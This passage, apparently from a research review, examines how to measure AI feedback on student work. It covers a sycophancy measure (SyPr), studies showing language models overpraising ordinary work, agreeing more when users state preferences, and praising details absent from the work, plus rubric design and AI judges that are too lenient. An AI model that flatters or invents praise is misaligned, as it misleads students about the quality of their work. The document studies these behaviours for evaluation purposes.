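The teachers' labels are the fairer test because SyPr's parameters came from the authors' judgements. But the teachers agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.581) and less with the authors (0.454 on average). People recognise excessive praise but disagree about where it begins. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept this and leave the parameters adjustable, so a school could re-estimate them from its own teachers' labels.

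Consulting outsiders improves on earlier work. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the studies it reviewed had measured how people perceive sycophantic responses. It recommends a term such as "agreeableness bias" for studies that don't measure this. But the teachers were rating praise given to others, and recipients may judge praise of their own work differently.

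The benefit of considering the context also varies by model. With parameters estimated from GPT-5.4's responses, SyPr ranked Claude's responses with an AUROC of 0.815, only slightly better than observed praise alone (0.785).

### Where models praise too much

SyPr found excess praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Praise of any kind was much more common, from 68% of responses for GPT-5.4 to 88% for DeepSeek.

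The subject mattered more than the model. In moral reasoning, the rate was 41.9% for Claude, 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. Claude's rate was only 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry, where the questions were multiple-choice. The authors' own labels show a similar but less extreme pattern for Claude:

| Subject | Claude, SyPr | Claude, human labels | GPT-5.4, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
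| Moral reasoning | 41.9% | 29.6% | 49.6% |
| Economics | 1.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Chemistry | 0.3% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| All subjects | 12.0% | 18.6% | 17.0% |

The human labels cover a much smaller sample, so some of the difference is chance. But SyPr may exaggerate the contrast between subjects, and its ranking of the two models shouldn't carry much weight.

Models overpraised insight most often, describing ordinary contributions as unusually nuanced or sophisticated. Their praise for completing a task was much more often proportionate. One test used randomly generated sentences that only sound profound. When a user with a teacher's profile offered "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" "genuinely interesting". Essay feedback is probably closer to these cases than to multiple-choice chemistry, because it has no answer key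 and often comments on ideas.

Asking for an opinion also increased excess praise. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen. Students who ask for feedback are asking for an opinion, so the higher rates are more relevant to them. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 7.1% to 15.2%. The two conditions were the same size, so its overall rate should be the average of these, about 11%, but the reported rate is 15.1%. At least one of the figures for GPT-5.4 seems to be wrong.

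Models adjusted their praise far too little to the situation. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's responses into ten groups by warranted praise, summed across the three types. From the lowest group to the highest, average warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12, but observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The size of the range in warranted praise depends on the formula, but a student told "great work" by such a model still learns little about its quality.

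### Praise for things that are not there

SyPr doesn't check whether the praised feature exists. The language model that labels praise receives one sentence at a time, without the work, and the quality score describes the work as a whole. Invented praise can therefore score zero if the work is good enough.

The three messages about the 9:00 start show how this happens. Suppose a teacher gives the argument a quality score of 0.6 and expects 0.4 from this class. With the invented parameters from the arithmetic example, the argument warrants 0.90 of outcome praise. Plausible intensities for the praise in each message, treated as outcome praise throughout, give these results:

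| Message | Observed praise | Excess praise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

SyPr detects the flattery in Message A but gives B and C the same score. B's praise is modest enough to suit a fairly good argument, even though some of it is for a survey that doesn't exist. SyPr also can't show that C might have acknowledged a strength, such as the argument's mention of the parents' objection.

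The remedy is to check that each piece of praise describes the work accurately before calculating the excess. Praise for something absent from the work is unwarranted, however good the rest is, so all of it should count as excess. A rubric can also give invented praise its own error code. Raters sometimes need more than the current draft to make this check. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education*, one model praised a student for clearer learning objectives than in the previous design, which a rater could confirm only by comparing the two designs.

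### Whether praise should depend on the author

In SyPr, warranted praise depends only on how far the quality of a work is above or below what was expected of its author. With the real parameters, an essay with a quality score of 0.6 warrants 1.55 of each type of praise if its author was expected to score 0.3, but only 0.33 if the author was expected to score 0.8. A perfect answer from an expert who always gives them therefore warrants the same praise as a worthless answer from someone expected to know nothing.

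This may suit a conversation or a motivational message, since people interpret praise in light of what others expect of them. But in assessment, two students who hand in the same essay should be told the same thing about its quality. If the weaker student is told that the essay is excellent and the stronger one that it is adequate, at least one of those judgments is wrong.

The expectations may also come from stereotypes. *Marked Pedagogies* found that, for identical essays, models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism when the prompt labelled the student by race, language background or disability. An evaluator who expected less from those students would calculate that they warranted more praise, and SyPr would then miss some of the bias it should detect. The paper cites research showing that teachers also overpraise minority students and withhold criticism from them.

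Even without stereotypes, expected scores are hard to estimate. For a younger elementary-school pupil solving school maths problems, the researchers' estimate was 0.20, while GPT-5.4's was 0.70. A correct answer from this pupil would warrant about 2.8 of each type of praise under the first estimate and 1.6 under the second.

The validation study can't settle whether the amount of praise deserved should depend on who did the work, because both the researchers and the teachers worked from guidelines under which the same praise could be appropriate for one person and excessive for another. A version of SyPr that used only the quality of the work reached an AUROC of 0.863 on the researchers' labels, compared with 0.919 for the full measure.

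For assessment, it is safer to use one expected score for everyone doing the assignment, based on the standard for that grade. Teachers who want to recognise improvement can compare the work with the student's earlier drafts and say so ("This is clearer than your last draft"). Neither approach requires assumptions about a student's background.

### Where excess praise comes from

Early evidence showed that models adapted their feedback to what the user seemed to want. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The feedback became more positive when the user added "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the argument", and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The text was the same each time, so its quality couldn't explain the change. Those assistants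 are long obsolete, but the method still works as a test because a student's attachment to an essay should not change the assessment of its quality.

Sharma and colleagues suspected that training data contributed to sycophancy. Developers often train assistants on comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses. In 15,000 such comparisons, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose, although they also favoured truthful responses. Some sycophancy was present before the training stage that rewarded preferred responses, so preferences could not fully explain it.

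But agreeing is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, considered whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They analysed three collections of human preferences. In the one that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points.

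Much of this preference was for deserved agreement. When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, the gaps were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points. But one collection also had a gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims, so some preference data rewards undeserved agreement. These results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because people generally prefer flattery. They don't rule out an effect of preferences, since the researchers examined the data without training a model on it. The scale also combines praise with other forms of agreement, and recipients may like favourable messages more when the messages are about their own work.

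Grading instructions are another possible cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user. They then trained a small model with AI judges that used either these rubrics or rubrics favouring the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Still, developers who reward feedback for being supportive should check that their rubric doesn't define support as agreement.

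Information about the user had a larger effect. Adding a short profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The profiles were artificial and closely matched to the questions, so the effect in real use is probably smaller. Feedback tools that store student profiles should still be tested with and without the profiles.

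The wording of the request matters too. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to answer yes or no about everyday choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. The study measures agreement, not praise, but students can phrase a request for feedback in the same ways:

| User's wording | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | Baseline |
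| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | −7 points |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | +20 points |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | +24 points |

Newer models tended to resist "right?" more than older ones did, but 105 of the 106 models agreed more when the user simply stated a preference, including all those that resisted "right?" most strongly. Newer models may have learned to resist a particular phrase without becoming less sensitive to what the user wants, so the change may not be progress against sycophancy. A student who writes "I'm happy with this draft. Is it good?" might therefore get a more favourable answer than one who writes "This is good, right?"

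The baseline also affects the result. When Parikh changed the neutral question to "Should I go with Luna?" and the leading one to "I should go with Luna, right?", the average effect of "right?" grew from −7 to −17 points. Models agreed more often with the new neutral question, so agreement had further to fall. A study of praise that uses only one neutral and one leading request could therefore make the same model look more or less sycophantic depending on the wording, so researchers should test several versions of both.

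## Designing rubrics with error codes for grounding failures

No single test of grounding catches every fault. Message B's invented survey passes the shuffling test, generic comments can have a perfect supported share, and SyPr doesn't measure whether a praised feature exists. With a rubric, a written guide to scoring, one rater can check the same message for all of these faults.

Rubrics for feedback come in three main forms. A holistic rubric has a single score for the whole message. An analytic rubric has a separate scale for each property, such as accuracy or tone. A codebook lists error codes, which are named and defined faults that a rater marks where they occur in the feedback.

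| Form | What a rater might record for Message B | What the rater can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 4 out of 5 | Any fault at all |
| Analytic scales | Accuracy 4, specificity 5, tone 5 | Which statement is wrong, and what depends on it |
| Error codes | "Invented detail" at "The survey of 200 students you cite" | Strengths, and any fault without a code |

Analytic scales make a rater think about each property, but a good general impression can raise the scores on every scale at once, as padding did in the NeurIPS trial. A rater who uses error codes has to point to a phrase and show what is wrong with it.

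### The parts of an error code

A name and a definition leave raters too much room to differ. A usable code has six parts, shown here for invented detail:

| Part | Entry for "invented detail" |
|---|---|
| Definition | The feedback treats something as present in the work that is not there |
| Unit to mark | The shortest phrase that names the missing thing |
| Required evidence | What the rater searched for, and the closest passage in the work |
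| Example | "The survey of 200 students you cite" |
| Near miss | "Grades may have risen for another reason" |
| Severity | Critical if praise or advice depends on the detail, otherwise minor |

The number of errors depends on what the rubric treats as one unit. If it doesn't define a unit, coders could count one error in the sentence about the survey (the survey), two (the survey and its size) or three (those two and the judgement that the survey strengthens the point about sleep).

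Raters must provide evidence so that they don't mark a phrase just because it sounds suspicious. A rater can't quote a missing survey, so they quote the closest passage, which here is the student's remark that most of their friends get six hours of sleep.

A near miss looks like the fault but isn't one. Message C is a near miss because it suggests another reason for the better grades but doesn't claim that the student mentioned it.

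*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets similar rules for judging AI answers in general. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about exactly one requirement, and annotators write it before they see any answers. Two annotators work independently, and a senior reviewer keeps only the criteria they agree on. When AI judges chose the better of two answers, they were 27 percentage points more accurate with these criteria than with their own. The pairs were deliberately hard, and in many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

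### False praise and false faults in published rubrics

Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois wrote a rubric for feedback on short answers in which programming students explain what a piece of code does. Its five criteria are acknowledging what the student understood, identifying issues, giving guidance, concealing the answer, and using conversational language. Each has three levels, from 0 to 2. The team first tried four levels but couldn't tell them apart reliably.

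The first criterion scores praise. Feedback gets 2 points for acknowledging important things the student got right, and 1 point for "vague, general phrases (e.g., 'Good job')". It gets 0 if it "incorrectly praises incorrect/non-existent elements", praises more than the student's understanding deserves, or fails to acknowledge anything correct.

This ranks false praise below vague praise, which a scale for warmth would not do. But the lowest level combines faults that need different fixes. Message B could get 0 for praising a survey that doesn't exist, and Message C would get 0 for praising nothing.

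Message B is also hard to score. It correctly credits the student with considering the parents, so a generous rater could give it 2 points. Mixed messages like this may explain why the Illinois raters differed by two points more often than by one on this criterion. Depending on the pair of raters, they differed by two points in 14% to 21% of cases and by one point in 5% to 11%.

The criterion for identifying issues has the same weakness, because feedback gets 0 whether it misses the key fault or calls something correct a mistake. An earlier rubric by Koutcheme and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues summarise, separates these two errors. Its criteria are whether feedback identifies all the issues, identifies at least one, and avoids reporting issues that don't exist.

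Adding up the scores for each criterion hides further differences. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a student gives a line-by-line description of a function that prints two numbers in order. Two comments on this description both score 5 out of 10. One tells the student to think at a higher level but then gives away the answer. The other begins "Super close!" and asks about the student's use of the word "input", which isn't the main problem.

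#### Evidence and advice in the QuAL score

The QuAL score comes from medical education, where supervisors write short comments on trainee doctors' performance. It gives a comment up to three points for how well it describes evidence of the performance, one for making a suggestion, and one for linking that suggestion to the behaviour described.

That last point catches a fault that many scales miss. Message A would lose the point because it advises "more evidence" without linking the advice to anything in the argument. But the QuAL score doesn't check whether the evidence is real, and its raters usually see only the comment. Message B could score as high as C because it describes a survey in some detail and then gives advice about it.

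#### Hallucination labels in DeanLLM

Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, include false statements explicitly. DeanLLM is an AI "dean" that reviews an AI tutor's feedback before students receive it, and can send it back for rewriting. Its rubric has 16 dimensions:

- Six concern content, each scored from 0 to 2: alignment with goals, specificity, motivational tone, strengths, weaknesses and clarity.
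- Seven are yes-or-no labels for kinds of feedback, such as comments on next steps, on the student's process, or on the student as a person.
- Three are yes-or-no labels for hallucinations. The feedback conflicts with the assignment or the student's work, with itself, or with known facts.

Eight AI models each wrote 25 messages about artificial computer science submissions, which another model had generated based on real coursework. Three researchers independently labelled 16 of the 200 messages, with a kappa of 0.637, and then divided the rest among themselves to label.

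In one labelled example, a student's database script inserts 20 animals, 12 wild and eight bred. The feedback first gives the total as 12 and later, correctly, as 20. The rater applied two hallucination labels, one for a conflict with the work and one for a conflict within the feedback, and explained both by giving the two counts.

The team used 100 labelled messages to train GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, as a reviewer. On other messages, its labels matched the human labels 79.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.686. For the hallucination labels alone, kappa was only 0.362. The three researchers averaged a kappa of 0.704 on those labels, although that figure comes from only the 16 messages they all labelled.

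The human labels were also not fully independent, because the researchers could consult labels and explanations from two other AI models, o3 and o3-pro, when looking for hallucinations. The researchers then tested both models as reviewers, and o3-pro agreed best with the human hallucination labels, with a kappa of 0.430. Some of that agreement may have come from researchers following its suggestions.

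### A codebook for the argument about the 9:00 start

The following codebook covers the main grounding failures. It is illustrative, and a school would have to test it before use.

| Code | What the rater marks | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted observation | A statement that misdescribes something in the work | "You want to keep the 8:00 start" | Critical if praise or advice depends on it, otherwise minor |
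| Invented detail | A phrase that names something absent from the work | "The survey of 200 students you cite" | Critical if praise or advice depends on it, otherwise minor |
| Praise without a referent | Praise that names no feature of the work | "You should be very proud of this" | Minor |
| Praise beyond the work | Praise stronger than the work deserves | "What a wonderful piece of writing!" | Major |
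| Generic comment | An observation or judgement that would fit most other answers | "You state your position clearly" | Minor |
| False fault | A criticism of something that isn't wrong or isn't there | Advice to explain who ran the survey | Major, or critical if following it would spoil correct work |
| Missed major fault | A serious fault that the feedback never mentions | The jump from a later start to better grades | Major |
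| Advice unconnected to any observation | A suggestion that follows from nothing the feedback noticed | "Consider adding more evidence" | Minor |

The first two codes divide false statements by whether the feedback misreads something in the work or refers to something that isn't there. This division differs from the labels "contradicted" and "unsupported", which depend partly on how much of the work the rater can see.

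Three rules prevent most double counting and guesswork. Raters list the major faults in the work before they read any feedback. They give each phrase only one code, choosing the more serious if two apply. When they check for generic comments, they ignore words that only name the topic, so "Your case for a 9:00 start is well organised" counts as generic because a template could produce it for any argument.

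Coding the three messages gives this result:

| Message | Codes |
|---|---|
| A | Praise beyond the work (twice), missed major fault, praise without a referent, generic comment, advice unconnected to any observation |
| B | Invented detail (critical), false fault, missed major fault, generic comment |
| C | None |

Even without a total score, a developer can see that the system behind Message A needs to be more specific and less flattering, and that the system behind Message B invents things.

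### Severity weights and score caps

A total score requires a weight for each level of severity. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for writing rubrics automatically, gives minor, major and critical criteria weights of 1, 3 and 5. Translation researchers often use steeper weights. A common version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme for marking translation errors by type and severity, assigns 1 penalty point to a minor error, 5 to a major one and 25 to a critical one.

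| Message | Penalty with weights 1, 3, 5 | Penalty with weights 1, 5, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 |
| B | 12 | 36 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Flattery and a nonexistent survey score as equally bad under the flatter weights, but B scores as twice as bad as A under the steeper ones. The weights reflect a judgement about how much harm each error does, so statistics can't determine which set is right. Researchers should choose the weights before scoring and check whether their conclusions hold under another reasonable set.

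Multidimensional Quality Metrics also usually divides the penalty by the number of words, so that translations don't look worse merely for being long. That works for translation because the source text largely determines the length. In feedback it would reward padding, because doubling the length of Message B with empty courtesies would halve its penalty per word.

A score cap is an alternative to very steep weights. If each message starts with 20 points, loses points according to the weights 1, 3 and 5, and can't score above 5 if it contains a critical grounding error, then A gets 8 and C gets 20, while the cap lowers B from 8 to 5. A message with an invented survey could never earn a high score, however many good comments it also contained.

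Chen and colleagues' findings support some rule of this kind. Feedback with a total of 8 to 10 was generally acceptable, but a 0 on any one criterion made it unacceptable. These findings can conflict, since four 2s and a 0 add up to 8. However, treating every 0 as a failure would also reject Message C, which praises nothing. A cap should depend on a particular fault, such as an invented detail that the advice relies on, rather than on a 0 for any criterion.

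Qian and colleagues use the strictest possible cap. Their safety score is 100 if a message has no hallucination label and 0 if it has any. They compared this rule with a graduated penalty, which they concluded weakened the warning. But the strict rule gives the feedback about the 20 animals the same score as Message B, even though that feedback corrects its miscount later and the error affects none of its advice. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the rule still needs testing against student outcomes.

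Caps also make the total depend heavily on single decisions. In the version of Message C that refers to "the three pilot schools" instead of the next town's school, the student could probably work out what was meant, so one rater might call the error minor and give 19 points. Another might call it critical because the advice mentions those schools, and the cap would reduce the score to 5. It would be sensible to have a second rater confirm any error that triggers the cap.

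Scoring only by penalties also favors feedback that says almost nothing, and no choice of weights can solve this. A message that reads only "Thank you for handing this in" scores 17 out of 20, more than twice the score of either A or B, because its only error is missing the major fault. The total therefore needs to be reported alongside a measure of what the feedback achieves, such as coverage, which would be zero for this message.

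### Rater training and agreement on each code

Raters need practice to apply codes consistently. Chen and colleagues' three raters, who didn't know which messages came from an AI, went through three rounds of calibration. In each round, they scored 20 messages independently, discussed their disagreements, and refined the rubric. They then scored the remaining messages without discussion, and the median of their three scores became the final score for each criterion.

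Agreement still varied by criterion. Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.67 to 0.75 for concealing the answer but only 0.44 to 0.46 for identifying issues, even though the rubric described each level in detail. If raters can't agree on whether feedback has identified an issue, a written list of the faults in each piece of work would probably help more than a more detailed rubric.

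Researchers should report kappa for each code, because a pooled figure can hide low agreement on individual codes. The AI reviewer that Qian and colleagues trained had an overall kappa of 0.686, but its kappas for the three groups of dimensions were 0.315, 0.457 and 0.362. Another version, trained partly on written explanations, had a kappa of zero for content but 0.532 overall.

Pooling produces this effect because the usual answer differs between dimensions. Nearly all AI feedback is clear, and it rarely contradicts itself. A reviewer that always gave the top score for clarity and never marked a self-contradiction would usually be right without reading anything. Pooled kappa counts much of that success as agreement beyond chance.

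Kappa for a single code is unstable when the code is rare. Suppose two raters code 200 messages and each marks an invented detail in five of them. If they agree on four of the five, kappa is 0.79. If they agree on three, it is 0.59. A change in one message lowers agreement from good to mediocre, although the raters give the same answer for at least 98% of messages in both cases.

In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning*, two coders agreed on 97.6% of messages when judging whether feedback gave clear guidance, but kappa was −0.01. About 83 messages had two ratings, and these figures would result if each coder marked down a different one of them.

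Coding thousands of messages to find enough examples of a rare error takes a lot of work. Researchers can usually test a code more easily by adding known errors to some messages and checking whether raters find them. They must leave those messages out when estimating how often a system makes the error.

### Planted errors in medical answers

The most thorough recent test of this kind concerns AI answers to medical questions rather than feedback on student work. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether scores from existing medical rubrics fall when an answer becomes dangerous.

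They used three benchmarks that come with a list of criteria for each question. On HealthBench, for example, physicians wrote most of the criteria for individual questions. The experiment had four steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 answered each question.
2. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could occur in that answer. A wrong dose, for instance, requires a mention of medication.
3. Another model added one error and left the rest of the answer nearly unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and an AI judge checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's care.
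4. An AI grader scored the original and the altered answer separately, one criterion at a time.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers of each pair agreed 69% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error, such as overconfidence, that may do harm without changing the treatment.

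Most of the errors left the score unchanged:

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The main cause was missing criteria. For 66% of the altered HealthBench answers analysed, no criterion for the question covered the changed fact. A doctor writing criteria can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention urgent care, but can't list every number an AI system might get wrong. The rubrics detected wrong doses poorly, even though reviewers agreed strongly that such errors could change a patient's care.

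HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the extra criteria often broke the ties in favour of the wrong answer. A better grader helped somewhat. On one set of HealthBench pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the original higher in 39.8% of cases, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4.1, the benchmark's usual grader. Ties were still the most common result with both graders.

#### Criteria that name the error

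Farrow and colleagues then turned each of their 13 error types into a criterion and had GPT-4.1 apply all of them to the HealthBench answers. This is close to using a codebook. The table compares the results for seven of the types:

| Planted error | Benchmark's own criteria scored the original higher | Criterion for this error caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient told to wait when care is urgent | 72.8% | 43.6% |
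| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| Patient sent to emergency care needlessly | 46.6% | 86.4% |
| Omission of a critical step | 33.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 30.8% |
| Fabricated evidence | 18.8% | 90.6% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 15.8% | 16.7% |

The criterion for omissions caught only about five of 226. The team had reworded it after early tests, in which the grader marked omissions even when it had reasoned that nothing was missing. HealthBench's own criteria did much better on omissions, probably because many of them list what a good answer to that question should contain, but they favoured the wrong answer in 10.6% of these pairs.

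The same difficulty applies to the code for missed major faults. A rater told to look for anything important that the feedback left out needs a list of that essay's major faults to compare the feedback with.

The grader caught 90.6% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged only 1.1% of the matching original answers, but these figures overstate how well it detects fabricated evidence. When the team replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, which they had verified by hand, the grader labeled 29 of the 30 answers fabricated. Its stated reason was sometimes that 2026 was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it made the same mistake in eight of ten answers.

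The grader was evidently marking most of the added studies as fabricated, whether or not they were real. This hadn't shown up in the original answers, presumably because few of them cited studies in the same way. A control therefore needs to resemble the planted error in every respect except that it is correct.

The altered-work test provides such a control for feedback. Raters can code Message B once beside the original argument and once beside a version in which the student actually cites a survey of 200 students. The feedback is identical, so a rater who marks an invented detail both times is reacting to how the sentence sounds.

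The grader also confused the error types. It marked 72.5% of the answers that recommended a wrong treatment as meeting at least one criterion for a different error. Researchers who plant errors should therefore record which code raters choose, as well as whether they notice a problem. If raters regularly mix up two codes, it may be better to merge them.

Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim by web search, using 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. This caught about 78% of the planted errors but also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may be correct. Raters of feedback on student work can check its observations more easily because they have the work in front of them.

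### Ceiling effects

A rubric can also fail because nearly every message gets full marks. This ceiling effect leaves no room for a better system to score higher. *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* shows how it can affect a study's conclusions.

The study compared two rubrics for guiding GPT-5.1's feedback on 207 middle school answers about gases, one written by experts and one that the model derived from a general description of how students' explanations develop. Coders scored the resulting 414 messages from 0 to 2 on each of ten items. All 414 received a 2 for both scientific correctness and terminology. The average score for grounding in the student's answer was 1.97 with one rubric and 1.96 with the other.

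None of the differences between the methods was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the derived rubric can serve as an alternative to the expert one. That may be true, but the scale had little room to show a difference because both methods got almost full marks. Kappa could not be estimated for five of the ten items, including grounding, because the scores barely varied. The item with the most room to vary, whether feedback prompts students to reflect, had averages of 1.61 and 1.53.

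Perfect scores might mean that the feedback was excellent or that the coders missed its errors. Planting errors in 20 or 30 of the messages would have helped tell these apart. If the coders had caught most of the planted errors, their finding of no scientific mistakes would be much more convincing.

Ceiling effects can also be mistaken for careful judgement. Qian and colleagues found that human ratings tended to correlate across dimensions, which they attribute to the halo effect, whereas their AI reviewer's ratings were almost uncorrelated. They consider this an advantage of the AI reviewer, but it gave ten AI tutors average content scores between 91 and 99 out of 100. Ratings that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly, so the weak correlations don't show that the reviewer judged each dimension separately.

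### Writing weak feedback that passes the rubric

Planted errors test the codes that a rubric already has. Writing bad feedback that none of those codes would catch can show which codes are missing. Tkachenko and colleagues automate this for rubrics that score AI answers. A model writes weak answers that the current rubric may overlook. A separate AI reviewer, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists the answer's defects. Any defect the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion.

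In a second procedure, the model tries to write an answer that satisfies every criterion, and the reviewer lists what that answer still needs to be good.

This message would pass all eight codes for the argument about the 9:00 start:

> You obviously wrote this in a hurry. Your third sentence doesn't prove that the later start raised the grades. Fix it.

The feedback message names the major fault, makes no errors in describing the argument, and connects its advice to an observation. But nothing in the work supports its claim about hurrying, which shows that the codebook needs a code for unsupported claims about the student. The message is also rude and doesn't explain how to fix the problem. Those defects belong on separate scales for tone and usable advice, because including them in the grounding score would make it measure something other than grounding.

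After adding criteria, *Rubricon* removes some. It compares several answers from a stronger model with several from a weaker one and calculates an edge for each criterion:

edge = share of stronger answers that meet the criterion − share of weaker answers that meet it

The procedure deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could satisfy. Across five benchmarks, the resulting rubrics' rankings of AI answers had 9% higher alignment with expert rubrics' rankings than those of the best competing automatic method. That result is for the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the weak answers contributed.

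The deletion rule would be risky for feedback. Suppose a strong system writes messages like C and a weak one writes messages like A. A criterion that rewards naming something the student did well would have a negative edge, because A mentions the clear position and C mentions no strength. The rule would delete the only criterion that reveals this weakness in C.

*Rubricon* revises criteria after looking at answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues have annotators write criteria without seeing any answers. Researchers can use both approaches in turn by writing the first version of a codebook from the assignment, revising it with weak messages and planted errors, and then finalizing the wording before they score the systems they want to compare. The final comparison should use new messages, because codes that fit the practice messages perfectly may miss faults in others.

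## Using AI models to judge feedback

Coding thousands of feedback messages by hand takes weeks, so researchers often have a language model apply the rubric instead. Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) used a typical setup in *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*. They gave GPT-4 a programming exercise, a model solution, a student's faulty program and a feedback message about that program. GPT-4 answered yes or no to each of the three criteria in their rubric, and the researchers compared its answers with those of an experienced programming teacher.

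Other judges return a score for each criterion, a ranking of several messages, or a list of faults. A list is the easiest to check because a person can compare each fault with the work.

### What the judge needs to see

Message B's survey of 200 students sounds real to anyone who hasn't read the argument, and a language model can check it only by reading the argument. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that its sources didn't give the cost. A judge given only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it pointed to a passage with a price per square foot.

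Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho also had three models check 1,100 claims, with and without the document each claim was about. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a model catches and the share of sound claims it passes. Chance is 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but did about as badly without the document.

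A judge without the source may flag errors that aren't there rather than miss real ones. In another of their tests, such judges flagged 73–80% of the text in error-free answers, against 25–57% when they had the source. The wrong source was worse than none, and when the researchers swapped in a document from a different item, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A study that mixes up two students' files could therefore make good feedback look full of invented claims.

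Reference answers can help or harm a judge's accuracy. On questions with one correct answer, adding the answer to the source raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. For news summaries, adding a good human-written summary to the article lowered it from 0.77 to 0.62, because the judge flagged accurate sentences that the human summary did not cover. A model solution therefore suits a maths exercise, but a teacher's comments on an essay are only one of many good sets. A judge that compares Message C with them might reject its point about "everyone" just because the teacher didn't make it.

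A judge model can work from excerpts of a long text. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, though it made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A researcher can do the same with a student's essay.

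A judge that sees the student's work may credit feedback with finding a problem that the judge found itself. It could notice the weak causal step in the student's argument, for example, and credit Message A with finding it, even though Message A only asks for "more evidence". Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar risk in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, where a judge with access to an image may work out the answer itself and credit a response that never states it. They hide the image from the judge, but hiding the student's work would make grounding impossible to check. A better precaution here is to have the judge quote the words in the feedback that earn the credit.

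### GPT-4 as an early judge

Koutcheme and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of 150 feedback messages written by GPT-3.5. Its kappa with the teacher was 0.48 on whether a message mentioned every fault, 0.22 on whether it mentioned at least one, and 0.40 on whether it avoided invented faults. GPT-4 was also too favourable, judging 113 messages complete when the teacher accepted 82, and 106 free of invented faults when the teacher accepted 78. The published accuracy figures imply that it passed about half of the 72 messages in which the teacher had found an invented fault.

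GPT-4 then judged feedback from several models, including itself. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the study, about 70% of GPT-3.5's messages met all three criteria, compared with 99% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 was probably the better writer, but we can't tell by how much from a test in which it marks its own work. Koutcheme and colleagues advised against using the judge to vet individual messages before students receive them, but thought it could help compare prompts or models over many messages. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

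### The Illinois rating experiment

In a fuller comparison, Chen and colleagues took 90 student answers from an introductory Python course, six for each of 15 questions that ask what a piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants each commented on 30 of the answers, so every answer received three human comments, 270 in all. OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, commented on all 90. The three human raters scored all 360 comments on the five-part rubric without knowing the source of each one.

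| Author | Mean human rating (out of 10) | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant 7 | 9.63 | 65 |
| Assistant 4 | 8.67 | 37 |
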